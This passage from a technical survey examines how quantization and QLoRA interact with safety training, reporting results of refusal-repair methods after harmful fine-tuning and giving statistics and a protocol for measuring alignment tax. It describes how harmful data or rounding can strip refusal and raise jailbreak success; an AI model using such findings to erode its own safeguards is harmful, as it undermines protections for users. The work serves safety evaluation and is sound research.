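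loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ).

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability that the quantized model gave it before the patch, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from its own replies to those of the original model. If both models wrote the same reply to a prompt, the bracket stays at zero and training on that prompt does not change the model.

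The reference model is also quantized, so the loss doesn't count existing rounding errors as changes made by the patch. But the preferred replies come from the original model, so the patch counteracts any departure from that model. We therefore can't tell from the patch's success whether fine-tuning or rounding caused the damage.

The patch updates only some of the weights. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, averaged over many prompts. It then updates the highest-scoring weights and repeats the selection periodically. This table shows the effect of updating different shares of the 4-bit Llama model's weights, using UltraChat. MT-Bench rates helpfulness from 1 to 10.

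| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

Chen and colleagues updated only selected weights to preserve the model's usefulness. In this test, though, updating more weights made the model both safer and more helpful, so the main benefit of selection is speed. A comparison on another dataset supports this. Starting from a QLoRA model, ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both lowered attack success to 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 26.9%, so most of the repair comes from the preference training.

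With harmful or identity-shifting data, the patched 4-bit Llama model had an attack success rate between 12% and 14%, far below the unpatched models' rates but well above the original model's 0.3%.

It's unclear whether the patched model is an ordinary 4-bit file. The patch rounds its update and adds it to the quantized weights. If the update uses the base's grid, entries smaller than half a step round to zero. If it uses a finer grid of its own, the sum no longer fits in 4 bits. The patched 4-bit model takes 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for the QLoRA model, which suggests that it stores something extra. The main experiments also set the rank to 2,048, at which A and B together would hold as many numbers as a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix itself.

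### Restoring refusal during quantization

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs refusal in a fine-tuned model by changing how the quantizer rounds it, without retraining the model's weights. The quantizer has adjustable settings that rescale the signals in each layer and clip extreme weights. Normally, it would choose settings that keep each layer's output close to the original, but Q-realign does that only for harmless prompts.

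For harmful prompts, it uses a simple linear classifier fitted to each layer of the aligned model before fine-tuning. The classifier calculates w·h + b, where h holds the layer's activations averaged over the prompt, and w and b are fixed after fitting. A high score means that the prompt looks harmful. The quantizer then minimizes

log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

on harmful prompts, which moves their activations further to the harmful side. The idea is that fine-tuning blurred the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and that restoring the difference will restore refusal. The method uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and needs no example refusals. It took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

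Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA, in most cases on data that included some harmful examples, and rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. The harmful score is the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply. They measured accuracy on MMLU for models trained on Alpaca and on the training task for the others.

| Model and training data | Harmful score, fine-tuned | Harmful score, Q-realign | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Q-realign |
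|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, clean Alpaca | 3.1% | 0.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 5% harmful | 40.4% | 7.9% | 48.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 20% harmful | 51.0% | 11.0% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 56.5% | 12.7% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 21.5% | 3.5% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca, 10% harmful | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca, 10% harmful | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

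Averaged over five versions of the Alpaca data, from clean to 20% harmful, the harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6% and accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The closest competing method had an average harmful score of 12.7%. It leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when the model is in use, so it needs no special quantizer.

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Q-realign's harmful score on Llama was 13.6% and its MMLU accuracy was 45.4%. When the activations were also cut to 4 bits, the harmful score dropped to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly don't count the lower harmful score as an improvement in safety.

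These results cover the untuned 16-bit model, which had a harmful score of zero, and a fine-tuned model with a special kind of quantization. It is unclear whether the comparison model was quantized, because one part of the paper keeps the other methods in floating point while another quantizes the plain fine-tuned model. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ordinary rounding from that of the safety objective.

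Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on benign data gave a harmful score of 3.1% in the clean Alpaca experiment, but Q-resafe reports an attack success rate of about 42% after benign fine-tuning with QLoRA at both 8 and 4 bits. The effect of benign training on safety clearly varies. The datasets, training settings and system prompts all differed, and any of these could have affected the results more than quantization did.

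Neither repair method's main results cover over-refusal, which MMLU accuracy and scores on ordinary chat questions can miss.

### Why the interaction can have either sign

The approximation used earlier for rounding errors also describes the interaction. With C again standing for compliance and H for its curvature, small changes give

C(W + D + E) − C(W + D) − C(W + E) + C(W) ≈ DᵀHE.

The separate effects of the adapter D and the rounding error E cancel, leaving a term that depends on how the two combine. Another quantizer produces a different E, which can reverse the sign of this term even if the adapter stays the same.

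Rounding a merged model back onto its own grid can have a more drastic effect. If it erases the adapter entirely, the fine-tuned 4-bit model becomes identical to the untuned one. In the invented example, the fine-tuned 4-bit model would then refuse 92% of requests instead of 60%, and the interaction would be +15 points, cancelling the 15 points lost to fine-tuning.

Weakening an adapter that increased refusal makes the model comply more, while weakening one that reduced refusal makes it refuse more. In the second case, a developer who tested only the 4-bit merge could approve an adapter that is unsafe when served separately.

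None of these four studies clearly shows that rounding weakens refusal taught by an adapter. The closest result is from Liu and colleagues' safety-trained Llama model, where attack success rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, a change small enough to be chance. When activations were also rounded to 4 bits, it rose to 14.7%, which is a real loss. But the model without the extra training did worse at both settings, so the training still helped. The reversal of unlearning at 4 bits is stronger evidence that rounding can undo a trained restraint, though it concerns knowledge rather than refusal.

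One result hints at the opposite effect. After training on the two larger harmful sets, Gemma's attack success rate was 69% to 70% in 16 bits, about 66% with 4-bit AQLM, and 62% to 63% at 8 bits. If rounding had weakened the harmful update, the 4-bit model should have recovered more than the 8-bit one, so AQLM's different training is the likelier explanation.

In the Q-resafe results, models with both harmful fine-tuning and quantization usually complied with harmful requests more than models with the fine-tuning alone. This held for every 4-bit Llama model trained on identity-shifting or harmful data. At 8 bits, two of the AQLM models trained on harmful data complied slightly less than their 16-bit counterparts.

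## Precision as a confounder in measuring the alignment tax

Developers measure the alignment tax by comparing benchmark scores from before and after alignment training. With QLoRA, the precision of the weights often changes between the two measurements. A developer who compares a 16-bit base model with an adapter on a 4-bit base counts the effect of rounding as part of the alignment tax.

### Splitting the measured tax

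Let S(·) be a model's score on a benchmark. The drop from the original model to the QLoRA-trained one has two parts:

S(W) − S(W4 + D) = [S(W) − S(W4)] + [S(W4) − S(W4 + D)].

The first bracket is the cost of quantizing the base, and the second is the cost of the adapter at 4 bits. Here are some invented scores:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit base | W | 64.0 |
| 4-bit base | W4 | 62.5 |
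| Adapter on the 4-bit base | W4 + D | 61.5 |
| Adapter merged into the 16-bit weights | W + D | 63.2 |

The trained model scores 2.5 points below the 16-bit base, which gives a naive estimate of the alignment tax. Rounding the base accounts for 1.5 of those points, and the adapter accounts for the other 1.0. In 16 bits, the same adapter lowers the score by 0.8 points.

Mixing precisions can also hide a tax. If the developer compares only the 4-bit base with the 16-bit merge, the score rises from 62.5 to 63.2. Alignment appears to have improved the model by 0.7 points, although the adapter lowered the score at both precisions. Returning to the original weights raised the score by 1.5 points, and the adapter lowered it by 0.8.

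The two matched taxes differ by 0.2 points, which is the same kind of interaction as in the two-by-two table of refusal rates. If the difference is large, no single number describes the tax, and the developer should report it at each precision.

The 0.8 figure is also specific to an adapter trained on W4 and then moved to W. An adapter trained on W from the start could have a higher or lower tax, so 0.8 is not the tax of ordinary 16-bit LoRA.

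The naive figure is useful for someone choosing between the 16-bit base and the aligned 4-bit model, since it gives the total loss from choosing the latter, 2.5 points. However, not all of that loss is an alignment tax.

### Three comparisons that mix the costs

Comparisons between QLoRA and full fine-tuning often mix the alignment tax with the loss from quantization. Suppose full fine-tuning on the same data produces a 16-bit model that scores 62.8, a tax of 1.2 points. QLoRA's naive tax is about twice as large, but its matched tax of 1.0 is slightly smaller. A developer who plans to deploy in 4 bits needs to quantize the fully fine-tuned model as well. If rounding also lowers that model's score by 1.5 points, it scores 61.3, just below QLoRA's 61.5.

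The MMLU comparison by Dettmers and colleagues shows that adapters on 16-bit and NF4 bases reach about the same final accuracy, which is the relevant result for choosing a training method. But the table omits the untuned bases' scores at each precision, so it alone can't show whether the adapters produced equal gains. If rounding lowered the base's accuracy by one point, the adapter on the 4-bit base gained an extra point to reach the same total. If rounding had no effect, both adapters gained about the same amount.

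Another common shortcut is to take the 16-bit base score from a model card or an earlier paper, but scores can differ between papers even when the experiments are nominally identical. For LLaMA 13B with a QLoRA adapter trained on FLAN v2, Dettmers and colleagues report 50.7% on MMLU, while the QA-LoRA paper reports 51.9%. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the adapter's tax in the example. For the 65B model, both report 63.9%. Sandha and colleagues' gain on Terminal-Bench was also larger when measured against NVIDIA's published score than against the base model run in their own set-up.

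Prompt wording is one source of such gaps. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tried three MMLU prompt templates on four models and found that accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model. They used only 50 questions per template, so a single question is worth two points and the size of the effect is uncertain. The variation is still a good reason to use the same template for both models in a comparison.

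The reference precision can also vary within one study. Kadadekar compared each quantized model with its FP16 version or, if there wasn't one, with the highest precision available. Judging by the number of 8-bit comparisons, two of the six models seem to have had an 8-bit reference. That probably made little difference, but a 4-bit reference would have hidden most of the degradation from rounding. Masud and Shefa avoided the problem in their panda experiment by quantizing neutrally trained control models the same way as the models with the preference.

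Developers also use tests of an adapter as evidence about a merged release. In the example, a developer might test W4 + D, merge the adapter into W, and publish the merged model with a reported score of 61.5 when it actually scores 63.2. The reported capability score is then slightly too low. The refusal rates in the report were also measured on W4 + D, so they could be too high or too low for the published model.

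Requantizing W4 + D to its original format can give an even more misleading result. If rounding erases D, the released model scores 62.5, the same as the 4-bit base, and the matched tax is zero only because the effect of alignment training has been lost. A tax near zero is therefore a good result only if the released model still shows the behaviour that the adapter taught.

### How many questions a one-point tax needs

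A benchmark with n questions estimates an accuracy p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and a score of 62.5%, the standard error is 1.5 points. If the 4-bit base and the aligned model answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, more than twice the 1.0-point tax.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Let b be the number of questions that only the base answers correctly, and c the number that only the aligned model answers correctly. Then

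measured tax = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(churn/n),

where churn is (b + c)/n, the share of questions whose score changes. With b = 55 and c = 45, the tax is 1.0 point and churn is 10%. The standard error is also 1.0 point, so this result is still compatible with no tax.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the changed answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version for compressed models. If neither model is better, each change is equally likely to favour either one. Out of 100 changed answers, at least 55 would then favour a given model about 18% of the time. The split would have to be at least 59 to 41 for the one-sided probability to fall below 5%.

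The standard error also gives the smallest tax that a test is likely to detect. Zhuang and colleagues adapt a standard formula for planning paired tests:

minimum detectable tax ≈ 2.8 × √(churn/n).

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detection with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The table applies the formula to several test sizes and adds the case where each model answers different questions, assuming scores near 62%.

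| Questions | Same questions, 5% churn | Same questions, 10% churn | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 7,840 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

Detecting a one-point tax at 10% churn takes about 7,840 questions when both models answer the same ones. The formula for independent samples gives about 37,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the efficiency lost by applying that formula to paired results.

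Zhuang and colleagues' pilot shows how easily a small loss from rounding can go undetected. They compared FP16 with NF4 for four models on four benchmarks, with 500 questions for each combination. The largest change was 3.2 points, below the 4.0-point threshold at 10% churn. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, all eight changes were losses of 0.4 to 0.8 points. None is convincing alone, but eight losses out of eight would be unlikely if rounding had no effect. The team hadn't kept the answers to individual questions, so they couldn't run paired tests or measure churn.

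Sampling several replies to each question reduces noise when a benchmark is small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, as an example. With one reply per problem, even a paired comparison has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over many replies lowers it to 1 or 2 points.

Large benchmarks have the opposite problem, because most of the computing time goes to questions that are not borderline for either model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its replies, and its score never changed on 5,604 of them. The other 6,428 questions contained 86% of the changes that 4-bit quantization caused. A developer who tests only those 6,428 should still divide b − c by 12,032, because dividing by the smaller number would make the tax look almost twice as large.

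A paired test compares two particular models. Training again with a different seed could produce an adapter with a different alignment tax, so a claim about QLoRA as a method needs several training runs at each precision.

### Changed answers under a steady average

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within two points of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

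Rounding disturbs right answers less often than wrong ones because models tend to choose their right answers by a wider margin. The number of right answers that become wrong therefore exceeds the reverse by less than one would expect. In one 4-bit build of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. On a 1,000-question test with 640 right answers before rounding, those rates would turn 32 right answers wrong and change about 48 wrong answers. If a little over a third of the 48 became right, the score would fall by about 1.5 points, while nearly 5% of the questions would switch between right and wrong.

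The paper proposes the share of flipped answers as a measure of damage from compression, partly because models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation. Kübler and colleagues object that answers flip even in undamaged models. They ran several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, always choosing the most likely token.

| Change from the baseline | Accuracy | Answers that flipped |
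|---|---|---|
| None | 42.43% | – |
| Same command, run again | 42.45% | 1.3% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 42.45% | 2.4% |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 42.58% | 2.7% |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 42.51% | 2.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 42.32% | 4.5% |
| FP8 weights and activations | 42.48% | 8.7% |
| FP8 attention and KV cache | 41.65% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 40.70% | 12.6% |

The two FP8 versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one lost accuracy. Its loss of 0.79 points is more than four times the paired standard error of 0.19. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.44, and the loss would be less than two standard errors from zero.

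The alignment tax is the lost capability, which the net change measures. Churn measures how differently the model behaves. High churn is not a tax, though it can matter to a user who relies on particular answers.

### The 8-bit build as a reference for noise

An 8-bit build can serve as a reference for noise in benchmark scores, as it did for refusal labels in Kaya's experiment. If a developer measures a 0.8-point drop at 4 bits and a 0.6-point drop at 8 bits on the same test, they have little reason to attribute the whole 0.8 points to 4-bit precision.

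Using 8-bit weights may itself slightly reduce capability. In Kübler and colleagues' results, a test that pools all the questions showed no significant loss from 8-bit weights (p = 0.21), but a test for the worst drop on any one benchmark and another that combines the separate benchmark results both gave p-values of about 0.013. Running the unrounded model twice with different batch sizes gives a cleaner reference because the weights are identical.

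Failing to detect a tax also doesn't show that it is negligible. Kaya called two builds equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lay entirely within 5 points of zero. That margin would be too wide for most capability claims. To show that a tax is within one point of zero, a developer would need about 8,600 questions at 10% churn, assuming the true tax is zero and accepting a 20% risk of an inconclusive result.

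### Same weights, different scores

Identical weights can give different answers because computers round sums as they go, so the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds the total up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

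Software picks that order for speed, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the model handles at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch, even if the model always picks the most likely token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that changed text.

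*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500. The first two models reason at length before answering.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
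|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The same Llama model, tested in BF16 on two of these set-ups, would typically get MATH500 scores about 1.3 points apart (√2 × 0.94), which is more than the tax in the worked example. Small differences have more chances to change the answer when the reasoning is long, so estimates of a "safety tax" in reasoning models need particular care.

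Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits nearly removes this variation. Yuan and colleagues offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run that always picks the most likely token. They recommend that developers with enough computing power sample randomly over several runs and report the average with error bars.

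Random numerical flips add to churn, so a paired test already allows for them. But a difference in software can systematically favour one model, and adding more questions won't average that out. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five models in FP16 with Transformers and five other programs, using the same prompt template, one request at a time and no random sampling. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.2% with Transformers and llama.cpp but 74.3% with Ollama. Ollama runs on llama.cpp, so its default settings are a more likely cause than floating-point arithmetic.

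The size of the software effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's GSM8K scores ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, while Qwen3 4B's stayed within 0.4 points. A developer therefore can't measure the offset on one model and subtract it from another model's score. The success rate of jailbreak prompts against the DeepSeek model also differed by 8.9 points between programs.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found that the software wrapped around a model can affect its scores as much as the engine that runs it. Passing prompts through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, changed Llama 3.2 1B's scores by 4.9 points on average, even with the same model and engine. Switching the engine from Transformers to vLLM barely changed the scores of Llama and Gemma but moved those of Qwen2.5 1.5B by 2.5 points on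 average. The researchers attribute the Qwen result to differences in arithmetic. However, the change was significant on 10 of 11 measures, and random rounding differences should mostly cancel over thousands of questions, so something else may have contributed.

Software bugs occasionally lower the score of a quantized model. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B score 17.7%, compared with 57.2% in 16 bits. A spot check of the same file in Transformers showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in vLLM.

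These effects are a particular hazard for QLoRA because the release often runs in different software from the adapter. A developer might test the adapter in Transformers and the release, a GGUF file, in Ollama. The change in score then combines the effects of the merge, the new rounding and the new program. Kaya dealt with this by also converting the 16-bit originals to GGUF and comparing each Q4_K_M build with an original running in the same program.

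### An evaluation protocol

The most important comparison is between the released model and a base model that went through the same steps without the adapter. If the release is Q(W + D), the matching base is Q(W), made with the same method, format, tool and calibration text. If the release is a merge rounded back to its training format, Q(W4 + D), the matching base is W4. Other comparisons separate the remaining effects. D4 and D16 are again adapters trained on the 4-bit and 16-bit bases with the same data.

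| Reference | Compared with | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|---|
| W | W4 | Cost of rounding the base for training |
| W4 | W4 + D, adapter separate | Tax of the adapter on its training base |
| W | W + D | Tax of the same adapter in 16 bits |
| W4 + D, adapter separate | Merged 16-bit file | Effect of merging, including any change of base |
| Q(W) | Q(W + D) | Tax at the release precision |
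| W | Q(W + D) | Total cost of alignment and rounding |
| W + D16 | W4 + D4 | Effect of training and running on a 4-bit base |
| W + D | 8-bit build of W + D | Effect of a very small rounding error |
| Q(W + D) | Same file, different batch size | Numerical noise |

Weight precision should change only where the table calls for it. The precision of the activations, the KV cache and the arithmetic should stay fixed, along with the inference program and its version, the hardware, the batch size, the prompt template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the reply length limit. If a format runs only in its own program, the developer should run the 16-bit reference in that program too.

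Q(W) and Q(W + D) have similar but not identical rounding errors, so part of their difference may be specific to those two builds. Repeating the comparison with a second quantizer shows how much the result depends on the build.

Before running the tests, the developer should choose the smallest tax worth detecting, estimate the churn and calculate the number of questions. Each result should then include:

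- **Capability:** the score on each benchmark, the counts b and c, and the paired difference with a confidence interval. A pooled test gives every question equal weight, so a separate check for the worst benchmark is useful, with a correction for testing several.
- **Refusal:** the same figures for harmful requests, with the share of incoherent replies listed separately.
- **Over-refusal:** the same figures for harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones.

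Refusal and over-refusal tests also need enough prompts. If 10% of prompts change outcome between two versions of a model, a test using the 250 safe prompts in XSTest can reliably detect only shifts of about 5.6 points or more in the refusal rate. With 1,000 prompts, that minimum falls to about 2.8 points.

The developer should also read a sample of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong. If an aligned model declines a harmless biology question, it loses a point even though it may know the answer. More biology training won't fix this over-refusal. Formatting can cause similar errors. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a mathematics benchmark for the 70B model because a mismatch in how the software read the answers left even the 16-bit original with a score close to zero.

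A developer with little computing time can start by testing W, Q(W) and Q(W + D). The drop in capability from W to Q(W) comes from rounding the base to the release format, the drop from Q(W) to Q(W + D) is the alignment tax at that precision, and the drop from W to Q(W + D) is the total. Comparing the refusal rates of Q(W) and Q(W + D) shows whether the released model still has the behaviour that alignment training was meant to produce.
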